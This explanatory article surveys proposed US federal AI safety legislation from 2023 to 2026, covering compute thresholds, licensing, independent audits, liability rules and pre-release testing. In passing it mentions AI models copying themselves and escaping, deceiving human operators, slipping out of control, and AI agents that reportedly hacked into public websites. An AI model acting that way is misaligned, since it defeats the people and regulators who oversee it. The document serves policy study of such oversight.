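# Proposed US federal AI safety bills of 2023 to 2024: independent auditors at frontier labs, liability rules and pre-release model review

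## How Congress approached frontier AI in 2023 and 2024

During the 118th US Congress, from January 2023 to January 2025, senators and several outside groups drew up plans to make the most advanced AI systems safer. The plans combined three ideas to varying degrees: independent audits of developers, developer liability for harm caused by their systems, and government review of systems before release. Congress enacted none of the plans, but later bills and presidential orders took up parts of these ideas.

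Most of these plans were mainly aimed at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In the spring of 2023 that meant GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, and a few rivals. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that computers adjust during training by processing enormous quantities of text, images and other data. Most of the plans were not designed for systems such as a bank's credit-scoring program, although these can also do a lot of harm.

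### Training compute as the legal trigger

If a statute covers training as well as release, a company has to know whether it applies before the model exists. This is difficult because frontier models are regulated for what they turn out to be able to do. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. Their examples included enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon and evading human control by deception. They conceded that the definition was too imprecise for regulators to use.

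Regulators can set a compute threshold, a number of training operations (additions and multiplications) above which a rule applies. Engineers can estimate a model's total in advance. For the usual kind of language model, it is roughly six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of data would take about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, which is close to 10^26. A data center performing 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at their theoretical maximum. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues thought 10^26 was perhaps more than anyone had yet used on a single model. A threshold at that level would therefore have exempted existing models and covered the next generation.

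The count of training operations is simple and objective, the developer knows it before training starts, and a company that can afford that much computing can probably afford to comply. The same authors also saw two defects. Algorithms improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, and a fixed threshold exempts increasingly dangerous models. They suggested lowering the threshold over time by formula. A developer could also publish the weights of a model just under the threshold, and somebody else could train it further.

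Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a compute threshold would be the easiest to draw, but he preferred to license models by what they can do, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). His two examples were changing a person's beliefs or behavior and helping to create novel biological agents. *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, gave an illustrative list of triggers, any one of which would suffice: 10^25 operations, 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens, or a set score on a capability test. The compute trigger would almost never matter, because a model under both the parameter and token limits uses at most about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The list as a whole would reach far smaller models than a threshold of 10^26 operations.

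By 2026 the executive branch had turned to testing capability directly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, uses classified benchmarks of a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". Under the order's text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency makes that determination, and developers give the government access through a voluntary framework. This meets Altman's preference, but developers can't work out their score on a secret test by themselves, as they can with an operation count.

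### Three ways to change what a developer does

In an outside audit, someone independent of the developer tests the model or inspects the developer's safety practices, and reports whether they meet a standard. The report changes behavior only if someone acts on it, such as a regulator, a large customer, an insurer or the developer's own board. The audit's value also depends on what the auditor can see. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, pointed out to the Senate Judiciary Committee that a test reveals little if its questions were already in the training data, so an auditor who cannot see that data may mistake memorized answers for ability.

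Liability rules make companies pay for harm after it happens, which gives them a reason to prevent it. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a billion-dollar accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. It reduces expected damages by $10 million, so a company that would have to pay those damages buys it, while a company beyond the reach of the courts saves $5 million by skipping it. The advantage of this approach is that officials do not need to know in advance which precautions are right. It works less well for very large disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it owns, and for harms that nobody can trace to a particular model.

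Pre-release review makes the developer wait. The company must show its evidence to an official while it can still fix or withhold the model, and in the strong version it may not proceed without a license.

Anderljung and colleagues made an early and fairly full case for licensing. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that safeguards on a released model can fail, and that models spread. After Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, users posted them on several websites within a week. Because punishing a company afterwards does not bring such a model back, Anderljung and colleagues favored a license to deploy models, similar to drug approval. They also raised the possibility of a second license to develop models, since thieves can steal a model before release and companies use models internally long before the public sees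 them. As precedents for a development license, they cited the special certificates that experimental aircraft need in the United States and federal registration for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens.

The same paper supports licensing only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and says that requiring licenses for the models of 2023 could be an excessive burden. It lists three other risks: licenses could concentrate power in the companies that hold them, governments might abuse the power to refuse them, and regulators who depend on industry for expertise could drift toward industry's views. Some contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the concern about industry influence arguably applies to the paper too, though this does not weaken the argument about irreversible release.

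### From the first hearing to the Senate roadmap

All three options came up on May 16, 2023, when the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law heard testimony from Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened the hearing by playing a statement written by ChatGPT and read by software that imitated his voice.

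When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific rules, Altman proposed an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, tests that a model must pass before deployment, including whether it can copy itself and escape, and independent audits against those standards. Marcus wanted a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before a product reaches 100 million people, and a monitoring agency that could recall it afterwards. Montgomery disagreed with both. IBM favored rules for particular uses of AI, enforced mainly by existing regulators, and she told Senator Lindsey Graham that she did not think a new agency was needed. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that rules about uses could work for a tool that the same person can use to write a joke or to produce material for election fraud. The Future of Life Institute later made much the same objection, that use-based rules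 suit systems built for one job but not general-purpose models.

Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, distrusted the agency for another reason. In his experience, companies end up controlling the agencies that regulate them. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. Altman replied that he thought people already could. Marcus said lawsuits would enrich lawyers and might take a decade or more. Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit is already a powerful tool. Both have a point. The threat of a lawsuit can deter a company even when courts are slow, but it does little about a danger the company has not noticed.

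A month later, on June 14, Senator Josh Hawley's office announced that he and Senator Richard Blumenthal had introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, 2023). The bill would keep AI companies from using the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for other people's content. The two senators released a broader framework in September. By then the Senate's leadership had started a separate process. The subcommittee held a hearing on September 12, one day before the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, hosted the first "AI Insight Forum" (Miller, *Transcript*, 2023). The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, made up of Schumer and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, held nine of these forums that fall, with more than 150 experts in all. One forum dealt with privacy and liability, and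 another with safeguarding against AI risks.

The White House moved faster than Congress, and President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its section on frontier models used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defense (Federal Register, 2023). The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models." The companies had to disclose their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of red-teaming (structured attempts to make a model behave dangerously). Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters capable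 of 10^20 operations per second had to report those as well.

These reporting duties gave no official the power to stop a release. A developer whose tests went badly had to report the results but could still publish the model. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 actions revoked in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). A president can revoke an executive order alone, but repealing a statute takes another act of Congress, which is the main practical reason safety advocates wanted a statute.

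The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its conclusions on May 15, 2024, as a 31-page "roadmap". The group set a goal of at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI innovation and left most of the rules to the Senate's committees. It asked the committees to consider a risk regime based on capabilities, with proxy measures where tests fall short, and to hold developers accountable for harm to consumers. But the roadmap contained no specific legislation of its own (The Washington Times, 2024), and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found minimal calls for explicit guardrails in it.

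### What kind of text, and how far it got

The plans are easy to confuse because people called many of them "bills". A framework is a statement of principles, often a page or two, in which a senator explains to colleagues and lobbyists what a law should do, without legal wording to vote on. A model bill includes legal wording, with definitions, powers and penalties, but an outside group wrote it and it has no standing in Congress until a member adopts it. An introduced bill has a sponsor and a number and goes to a committee, where most bills stop. To become law, a bill normally needs the committee's approval, a majority in both chambers for identical text, and the president's signature.

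A senator may ask for unanimous consent to pass a bill immediately, and if nobody objects, it passes without a recorded vote. A single objection blocks the request. The sponsor must then compete for floor time and will usually need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. A blocked request therefore shows that at least one senator opposed the bill, but not how many would have voted for it.

Each Congress lasts two years, and when it ends, every bill that has not become law lapses. A sponsor who wants to continue must reintroduce the bill under a new number and start again from committee. The 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

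| Date | Proposal | Sponsor or author | Type of text | Option | Furthest stage in the 118th Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 14, 2023 | No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Sens. Hawley and Blumenthal | Introduced bill | Liability | One objection blocked unanimous consent, December 2023 |
| September 2023 | Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Sens. Blumenthal and Hawley | Framework | All three | Announcement only |
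| April 2024 | Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act | Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group | Model bill | Review, with liability | Publication; no member introduced it |
| June 17, 2024 | Strict liability for the most advanced systems | Future of Life Institute | Policy recommendations | Liability, alongside audits and licenses | Publication |
| July 2024 | VET AI Act | Sen. John Hickenlooper and colleagues | Introduced bill | Audit, by voluntary standards | Senate Commerce Committee approved it |
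| December 2024 (framework in April) | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Sen. Mitt Romney and colleagues | Framework, then introduced bill | Review | Referral to committee |

### Why none became law

Some of the explanations concern Congress more than AI. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said at the May 2023 hearing that the Senate was designed to slow things down, and Senator Peter Welch thought Congress could not keep up with the technology. Senator Chris Coons noted that Congress had failed to regulate data privacy even though industry had asked for rules. The working group cited as an obstacle that no single committee has jurisdiction over AI, then handed the work back to the committees. The Future of Life Institute warned in June 2024 that this would take time the Senate did not have, with a November election that could change its priorities and members.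 The law firm Mintz had already written in *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda Calling for $32 Billion* (2024) that comprehensive legislation was unlikely before that Congress ended.

The Senate had spent a year on AI, so slowness only partly explains the outcome. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, saw the outcome as a sign of deep uncertainty and no consensus about how to govern AI in *Senate AI Working Group's Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*. The transcript of the May 2023 hearing supports that reading. All the witnesses wanted Congress to act, but they disagreed over whether to regulate the model or its uses and whether a new agency was needed. Even supporters of an agency saw risks in it. Altman feared it could slow American companies while China advanced and impose costs on small firms that only large ones could bear, and Marcus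 feared rules that looked strict but only kept competitors out. Blumenthal added that unless regulators had money and scientific expertise, the companies would "run circles around them".

Disagreement had already hurt the bills' chances, and Congress then ran out of time. Romney's plan for pre-release review, the most developed in the Senate, did not become a bill until December 19, 2024, fifteen days before that Congress expired and Romney left the Senate.

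## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework: licenses, audits and lawsuits in one plan

On September 8, 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced a one-page "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act", which combined licensing, audits and liability. Blumenthal called it the first tough, comprehensive blueprint for enforceable AI protections and hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy (2023), a blog of the law firm Covington. The senators did not turn it into a bill in that Congress. In 2025 they introduced a narrower bill, which in some ways is a better guide to what a developer would face.

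### What the one page contains

The text from Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with a new, independent oversight body if they develop models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, or "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" like GPT-4. Only a few companies could build something like GPT-4 in 2023, but the high-risk category could include a ten-person startup that sells face-matching software to stadiums.

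To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The senators did not describe these programs. In ordinary regulatory usage, the terms would mean a process for finding and reducing dangers, tests before outsiders get the model, rules for the data that goes into the model, and a duty to tell the regulator when something goes wrong.

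The oversight body could audit companies seeking licenses. The government would conduct these audits, whereas most later proposals used private auditors. The wording covers only applicants, so it is unclear whether officials could audit a company again after granting it a license. This matters because developers keep changing their models after release.

The senators, both former state attorneys general, suggested that Congress consider giving state attorneys general concurrent authority to enforce the rules independently of the new body. A private right of action would let injured people sue under the statute themselves when a model breaches their privacy, violates their civil rights or causes other harm that courts recognize. The framework does not settle whether a plaintiff would have to prove carelessness. It would also make clear that Section 230 does not protect AI companies, an issue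 the senators had addressed in a separate bill in June.

The senators proposed strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff to guard against "capture", where an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates, and against officials moving back and forth between the two. The body would also run a public database with information about models, including significant incidents and failures that cause harm. The rest of the page deals with export controls, labels for AI-generated deepfakes, and a right to human review of automated decisions.

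### What a developer could not tell from it

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the subcommittee on September 12 that the framework left questions open by design. Such gaps are normal in a framework, but these left companies unable to tell whether they had to register or what would happen if they didn't.

The framework had no compute threshold, so a company planning a model somewhat smaller than GPT-4 that fall would have had to guess whether its model was "sophisticated". GPT-4, the only example named, was no help because OpenAI had not published how much computing it took. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked Smith whether the law should cover whichever models are the most powerful at the time or set a fixed threshold of capability or power. Smith said people were still working on the answer. He described the case of a university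 researcher's open-source model that does only four things well and needs few chips, but could help someone create a new virus, which makes any size threshold look inadequate.

The high-risk category has a different problem, because a developer often does not know how customers will use its model. If a company sells a general image-recognition model and a police department uses it to identify faces, the company may have to register because of the department's decision.

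Ossoff also asked whether the license would be for training a model, selling access to it or using it. Smith thought it would mostly be for deployment, and compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration certifying a new Boeing plane before United Airlines flies it. Developers might separately have to tell an authority when a training run begins and ends. Requiring a license for deployment rather than training could cost a company a lot of money, because it would learn of a refusal only after paying for the computing used to train the model.

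The framework also didn't set a test that the model had to pass. On a literal reading, a company could test its model thoroughly, discover that it helps people make nerve agents, file the result and still satisfy the condition of having a testing program. The senators surely did not intend this, but an official who wanted to refuse the license would need a standard to cite. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as minimum experiments combined with a license that depends on them. The framework required a license but set no minimum experiments. In a related analysis, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University argued that the government has to define safety, responsibility and the harms it wants companies to mitigate before it can license developers properly. CSET offered its work with the AI Incident Database, a catalog of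 past harms, as a place to start. Such a catalog is more useful for facial recognition, though, than for a catastrophe that has never happened.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told the subcommittee that industry turns procedural checks such as programs and audits into box-checking. He wanted duties of loyalty and care, liability for defective design, and outright bans on some uses, but he praised the framework for using many tools at once.

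The framework set no deadlines either. Developers could not know when the licensing body would open, how long its decisions would take, or whether models already on the market, including GPT-4, could stay there while it decided. A startup with a year's cash may not survive a nine-month wait that Microsoft could manage. Because the framework named no penalties, developers also could not weigh registering against ignoring the law.

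Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana concluded that the Senate was not nearly ready to write a comprehensive bill and would more likely take "baby steps".

### The supporters

Microsoft was the most prominent corporate supporter. In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) endorsed the licensing regime but acknowledged "a large variety of hugely important details" still to settle. At the hearing, he called licensing indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios but insufficient by itself. He also said existing agencies should keep their own roles; the Food and Drug Administration, for example, should keep approving drugs developed with AI.

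He also wanted to extend licensing to data centers. Developers of highly capable models would have to run them on licensed cloud infrastructure, whose operators would have to prove they protect it against attack. The rule has a real security argument behind it, since a data center is one more place to stop a system that goes wrong. Microsoft is one of the world's largest cloud providers, so the rule would also steer other developers toward its data centers or those of a few competitors.

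In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group with no such business interest, urged Congress to pass the framework. But it wanted specific criteria for which systems need a license, and thresholds that the regulator adjusts as algorithms become more efficient. It also wanted the licensing body to consider a developer's information security and its model's ability to write malware, design biological weapons, copy itself and deceive people. The group went further than the senators on liability, recommending strict liability, which applies however careful the developer was, for damage above $100 million.

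A day later, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023) backed a tiered regime similar to the senators', with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. It also proposed the standard for authorization that the framework lacked. A developer would have to demonstrate that its system is ethical, fair, safe and reliable, and that the system's potential benefits outweigh its risks. This standard would be very hard to apply, because nobody can list all the benefits and risks of a general-purpose model in advance.

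### Would licensing protect the incumbents?

The main objection to licensing is that it helps the companies it is meant to restrain. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this case in June 2023, three months before the framework, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argued that if only licensed companies may build the best models, a handful of firms will control them. Thousands of applications would then share the same security flaws, and a few providers would decide what chatbots may say to the public. They considered the lobbying for licenses itself a form of regulatory capture, because it would let AI companies dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

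They also thought licensing would not stop malicious developers, who would ignore it, and that catching them would require increasingly intrusive surveillance of data centers as training became cheaper. Their example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, which took 384 chips and 60 days to train. This was about 553,000 chip-hours, or roughly $800,000 at the lowest rental price they quoted. In TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly warned of "Orwellian" surveillance and doubted that China would follow the same rules. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that even a very large model's parameters would fit on a USB drive and that people who could not create models in America would create them elsewhere.

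The two halves of this argument conflict, since a license that nobody can enforce will not keep many competitors out, though both can be true if honest startups obey the law and criminals don't. The Falcon example is weaker than it looks because a license for frontier models would not have applied to Falcon. Those chips running at full speed for 60 days would perform about 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of a 10^26 threshold. Kapoor and Narayanan's better evidence is that the cost of training an image classifier to a given level fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. They concluded that a license could gain a few years at most. Whether that is a reason to reject it depends on when one expects the danger. The Center for AI Policy thought catastrophic risks could arrive within three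 to ten years, and on that view a delay of a few years would matter a great deal.

The framework partly addresses the capture problem. Conflict-of-interest rules can stop an official from owning shares in a licensed company or leaving to work for one, but not from depending on that company's engineers to explain the technology. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs are a better safeguard, because a federal regulator friendly to the industry cannot stop them from suing, and a public database would let outsiders notice if the regulator ignored repeated incidents. Hawley, who had told Altman in May that agencies end up under the control of the companies they regulate, could accept an agency more easily if companies could also be sued. But the senators did not address whether a company could use its license as a defense in court, which would allow capture of the agency to weaken the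 lawsuits as well.

The framework offers much less protection against concentration. It has no exemption for small companies, no limit on fees and no deadline for decisions. Smith, a supporter, told Ossoff that a license should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies can qualify. The Center for AI Policy proposed a fast-track exemption for systems that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as fraud detection. That would spare many small firms, though not a startup trying to compete with OpenAI. A high compute threshold would spare still more. The objection therefore applies most strongly to the framework's high-risk category, which would cover small companies regardless of how much computing they use.

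Dropping that category also has a drawback. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* warned that licensing is especially insufficient when it is limited to efforts above a certain scale. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), warned that a new AI "super-regulator" could duplicate or contradict the agencies that already have authority over AI. It favored incident reporting and third-party audits with government oversight.

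### From a licensing body to an Energy Department testing program

On September 29, 2025, the senators introduced a much more specific bill. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Senator Hawley's office, 2025) described a Department of Energy program to which developers would submit product information before deploying advanced systems. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, S. 2938, 2025) differs from the framework as follows.

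| Matter | Framework, 2023 | Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models; models for high-risk uses | Systems trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Developer's duty | Register and maintain four programs | Join the testing program and hand over material on request |
| Test result that blocks release | None stated | None |
| Deadlines for government | None | Program within 90 days of enactment; plan for permanent oversight within 360 days |
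| Penalty | None stated | At least $1 million per day |
| Regulator | New independent body | Department of Energy |
| State enforcement and private suits | State enforcement suggested; private suits included | Neither |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Included | None |
| Public incident database | Included | None |

A developer can now work out whether the law applies. The trillion-parameter model described earlier would be just over the threshold with 17 trillion tokens of training data and exempt with 16 trillion. The duties start when a company takes steps to begin a training run, which answers part of Ossoff's question. The ban applies only to deployment, which means giving anyone outside the developer's custody access to the model, including by open-source release. A company could keep using an untested model internally, but it would risk the daily fine if it refused to take part in the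 program.

The bill also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system but does not define the phrase. A small firm that adapts somebody else's open-weight model might be covered, and the department could ask the firm for training data it has never had.

The department could demand code, training data and model weights. Its testers would try to provoke "adverse AI incidents", including deception of human operators, weaponization by foreign adversaries and loss of control. The definition of loss of control is broad enough to cover any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, even a chatbot that writes three paragraphs when asked for two. This breadth matters less because incidents affect what the department measures and reports, not whether the company may release the model.

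No test result would block a release, because the bill makes deployment conditional only on participation. The bill sets no time limit for testing an individual model, so a company could not be sure how long participation would delay a launch. The department would use what it learned to recommend standards and possibly licenses to Congress, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

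Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the bill a de facto regulatory scheme, despite its lack of formal regulatory powers, and noted that it provides no new money. The bill lists nationalization among the options that the department would develop in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise, not as part of the process before release. Reason, a libertarian magazine, misread the bill when it wrote that Hawley wanted developers to submit models "for potential nationalization" before deploying them.

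The lack of incident reporting is a more serious weakness. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, considers pre-deployment testing important but insufficient and wants developers to report what goes wrong afterwards. The framework had included such reports. The bill also makes it hard to lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution, which is about as hard as passing another law.

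The bill is also easier on small companies than the framework. Its threshold exempts nearly all small developers, which solves most of the problem of market concentration. But it protects less against regulatory capture because it omits the framework's conflict-of-interest rules, role for state attorneys general, private lawsuits and public database. If the Energy Department became too close to the companies it tested, the bill would give nobody else the power to intervene.

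### The push for a vote in 2026

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and the bill tracker LegisLetter lists no later action on its page *S. 2938*. In September 2026 the senators asked congressional leaders for a vote. In their letter, they cited recent cases of AI agents hacking into public websites and systems and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just publicly warned of existential risks from the companies' products, and several other bipartisan efforts gained attention that week.

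House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the November election, and President Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the election was essentially gone. By September 29, they were reporting in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a wider bipartisan bill before the election.

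Blumenthal again urged support for the testing bill, S. 2938, at a hearing on September 30, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Hawley, who chaired the hearing, used it to promote another planned bill, which would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The two senators were again pursuing government testing and lawsuits, now in separate bills. Most of the subcommittee's other Republicans stressed competition with China instead. At about the same time, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A single senator could stop S. 2938 the same way if its sponsors tried to pass it by unanimous consent. Unless Congress enacts it first, S. 2938 lapses when the 119th Congress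 ends on January 3, 2027.

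## The VET AI Act: voluntary standards for outside auditors

On February 5, 2024, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, told a conference in Boulder that Congress could not "let an industry with so many unknowns and potential harms police itself". AI companies were testing their own systems, and he wanted qualified outsiders to check the results, an approach he called "Trust, but Verify". In July he and Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, introduced the Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) AI Act, S. 4769, which would have created standards for auditors without requiring any company to hire one.

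### The case for outside auditors

In his speech in *Hickenlooper Proposes AI Auditing Standards* (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, 2024), Hickenlooper used social media as his main precedent. He said Congress had mostly let the platforms regulate themselves, and he blamed them for radicalizing terrorists, driving young people to suicide and exposing children to sexual exploitation. He also said that the government audits taxpayers instead of taking their word, and that without a baseline for audits, companies would hire the cheapest auditor willing to check off the requirements.

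Suppose a hospital is choosing between two medical chatbots, and both vendors advertise an independent audit. One auditor spent three days on a checklist, and the other spent three months trying to make the chatbot give dangerous advice. The hospital can't easily tell which audit was more thorough, so the vendor that paid for the better one gains little from it. If there were a common standard, the hospital could demand an audit that meets it.

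When the senators introduced the bill, Senator John Hickenlooper's office said that companies made claims about their training, red-teaming and risk management "without any external verification". The Center for AI Policy, endorsing the bill in the same announcement, said that many companies evaluate their models, but outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluations are complete, accurate and honest. The Center's description has held up better, because some outside checks do exist. But in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh wrote that safety claims still relied on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies had selected.

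### What NIST would have to write

The bill would give most of the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and has no power to regulate AI companies. Under the U.S. Senate's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), NIST would have one year from enactment to develop voluntary guidelines for "assurance", which means evaluating an AI system to verify claims about it or find its flaws. The agency would have to accept public comments on at least one draft for at least 30 days and review the guidelines at least every two years.

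The guidelines would identify standards on consumer privacy, harms to individuals, dataset quality, documentation and disclosure, and companies' internal governance. The list does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, although NIST could perhaps deal with them as harms to individuals. The bill has no compute threshold. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include a spam filter, but NIST would adjust its advice to a system's risks and intended use.

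NIST's voluntary standards would cover both internal and external assurance. In internal assurance, a company evaluates its own system, using staff whose reporting lines encourage impartiality and prevent conflicts of interest. In external assurance, a "nonaffiliated third party" evaluates the system. Either evaluator could verify what the company says about the system's functions and testing, or look for serious errors in the company's testing, risk management and governance. The external evaluator could also look for harm to society. The original bill gave internal evaluators that task too, but the Senate Commerce Committee removed it from their role.

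Companies would keep control of most of the process, and the bill contains no penalties. The developer or deployer (the organization that operates the system) would use criteria recommended by NIST to decide when to hold an audit and what it should examine. NIST would also recommend the minimum information and technical resources to give an auditor, but a company could give less. The guidelines would explain how a company "may" disclose the results, so it could keep a bad report secret.

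This freedom could make an audit misleading. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warned that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. For example, a developer might commission an audit of only its privacy practices and then advertise its model as independently audited.

The bill also provides no money. Dan Correa, chief executive of the Federation of American Scientists, endorsed the bill but stressed that NIST should have enough resources to lead on AI standards.

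### Who would count as independent

An outside auditor could not share ownership or corporate control with the developer or deployer of the system it examined, or employ anyone who also worked for them. It would have to be able to show that it was financially independent of them. It would also need expertise in data privacy and security and in AI risk management, as well as familiarity with the type of system involved.

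Financial independence is the difficult condition, because the bill does not define it and companies normally pay their own auditors. Suppose an audit firm earns $8 million of its $10 million annual revenue from one AI developer. The two companies share no owners or staff, but a harsh report could cost the firm four-fifths of its revenue. A strict reading would disqualify this firm, and perhaps every auditor paid by the company it examines. It is unclear who would then pay for audits.

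Garcia and Siegel Singh's memo for the Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign one to each audit, and fund the system with fees from companies that opt in. The companies would still pay, but they could not reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again.

The original bill required NIST to recommend qualifications for auditors. The Commerce Committee deleted that duty and left the question to an advisory committee of up to 20 people appointed by the secretary of commerce. Its members would have to include AI developers, organizations that assess AI, consumer advocates, civil rights groups and labor organizations, among others. They would study how other fields license or accredit independent inspectors and recommend what expertise, licensing, independence and accountability AI auditors should have. The secretary would only have to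 consider this advice, and the bill gives nobody the power to license auditors or disqualify bad ones.

The advice on auditors' qualifications would also arrive late, about 15 months after auditors could start using NIST's guidelines. The secretary would have 90 days after NIST published the guidelines to set up the advisory committee, which would then have a year to report. If the bill had become law on January 1, 2025, the guidelines would have been due a year later and the committee's advice around April 2027. A Commerce Department study of whether existing auditors had adequate staff, tools and computing power would have been due at about the same time as the advice.

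### The Thune–Klobuchar bill: companies certify themselves

Senators John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had introduced a stricter bill on November 15, 2023, with Hickenlooper and Capito among the cosponsors. The Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, S. 3312, set mandatory requirements but did not use outside auditors. Instead, companies would certify to the Commerce Department that their own "critical-impact" systems met federal testing standards.

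This certification duty fell on deployers rather than developers. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) defines a system as having critical impact if it is used in decisions about collecting people's biometric data without their consent, running critical infrastructure, or criminal justice, and poses a significant risk to safety or constitutional rights. If an electricity company used an OpenAI model to control part of the grid, the electricity company would certify the system. OpenAI would have to give it documentation about the training data, the model's size and design, its known risks and its permitted uses. If OpenAI offered the same model only as a general chatbot, nobody would have to certify it, even if it could help someone make a weapon.

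The deployer would have to assess the system's risks at least 30 days before putting it into use. It would then have 90 days from finishing the assessment to report to the Commerce Department, so officials might not see the report until two months after the system went live. They could not keep the system off the market based on the report.

The department would draw up a three-year plan for certification and issue testing standards. Once a standard took effect, each deployer would certify that its system complied, but could not do so if it would have known with reasonable care that the certificate was false or misleading in some important way. In the 2023 version, the maximum fine for a violation was the greater of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction. The department could also ban a deployer that intentionally broke the rules from using critical-impact systems.

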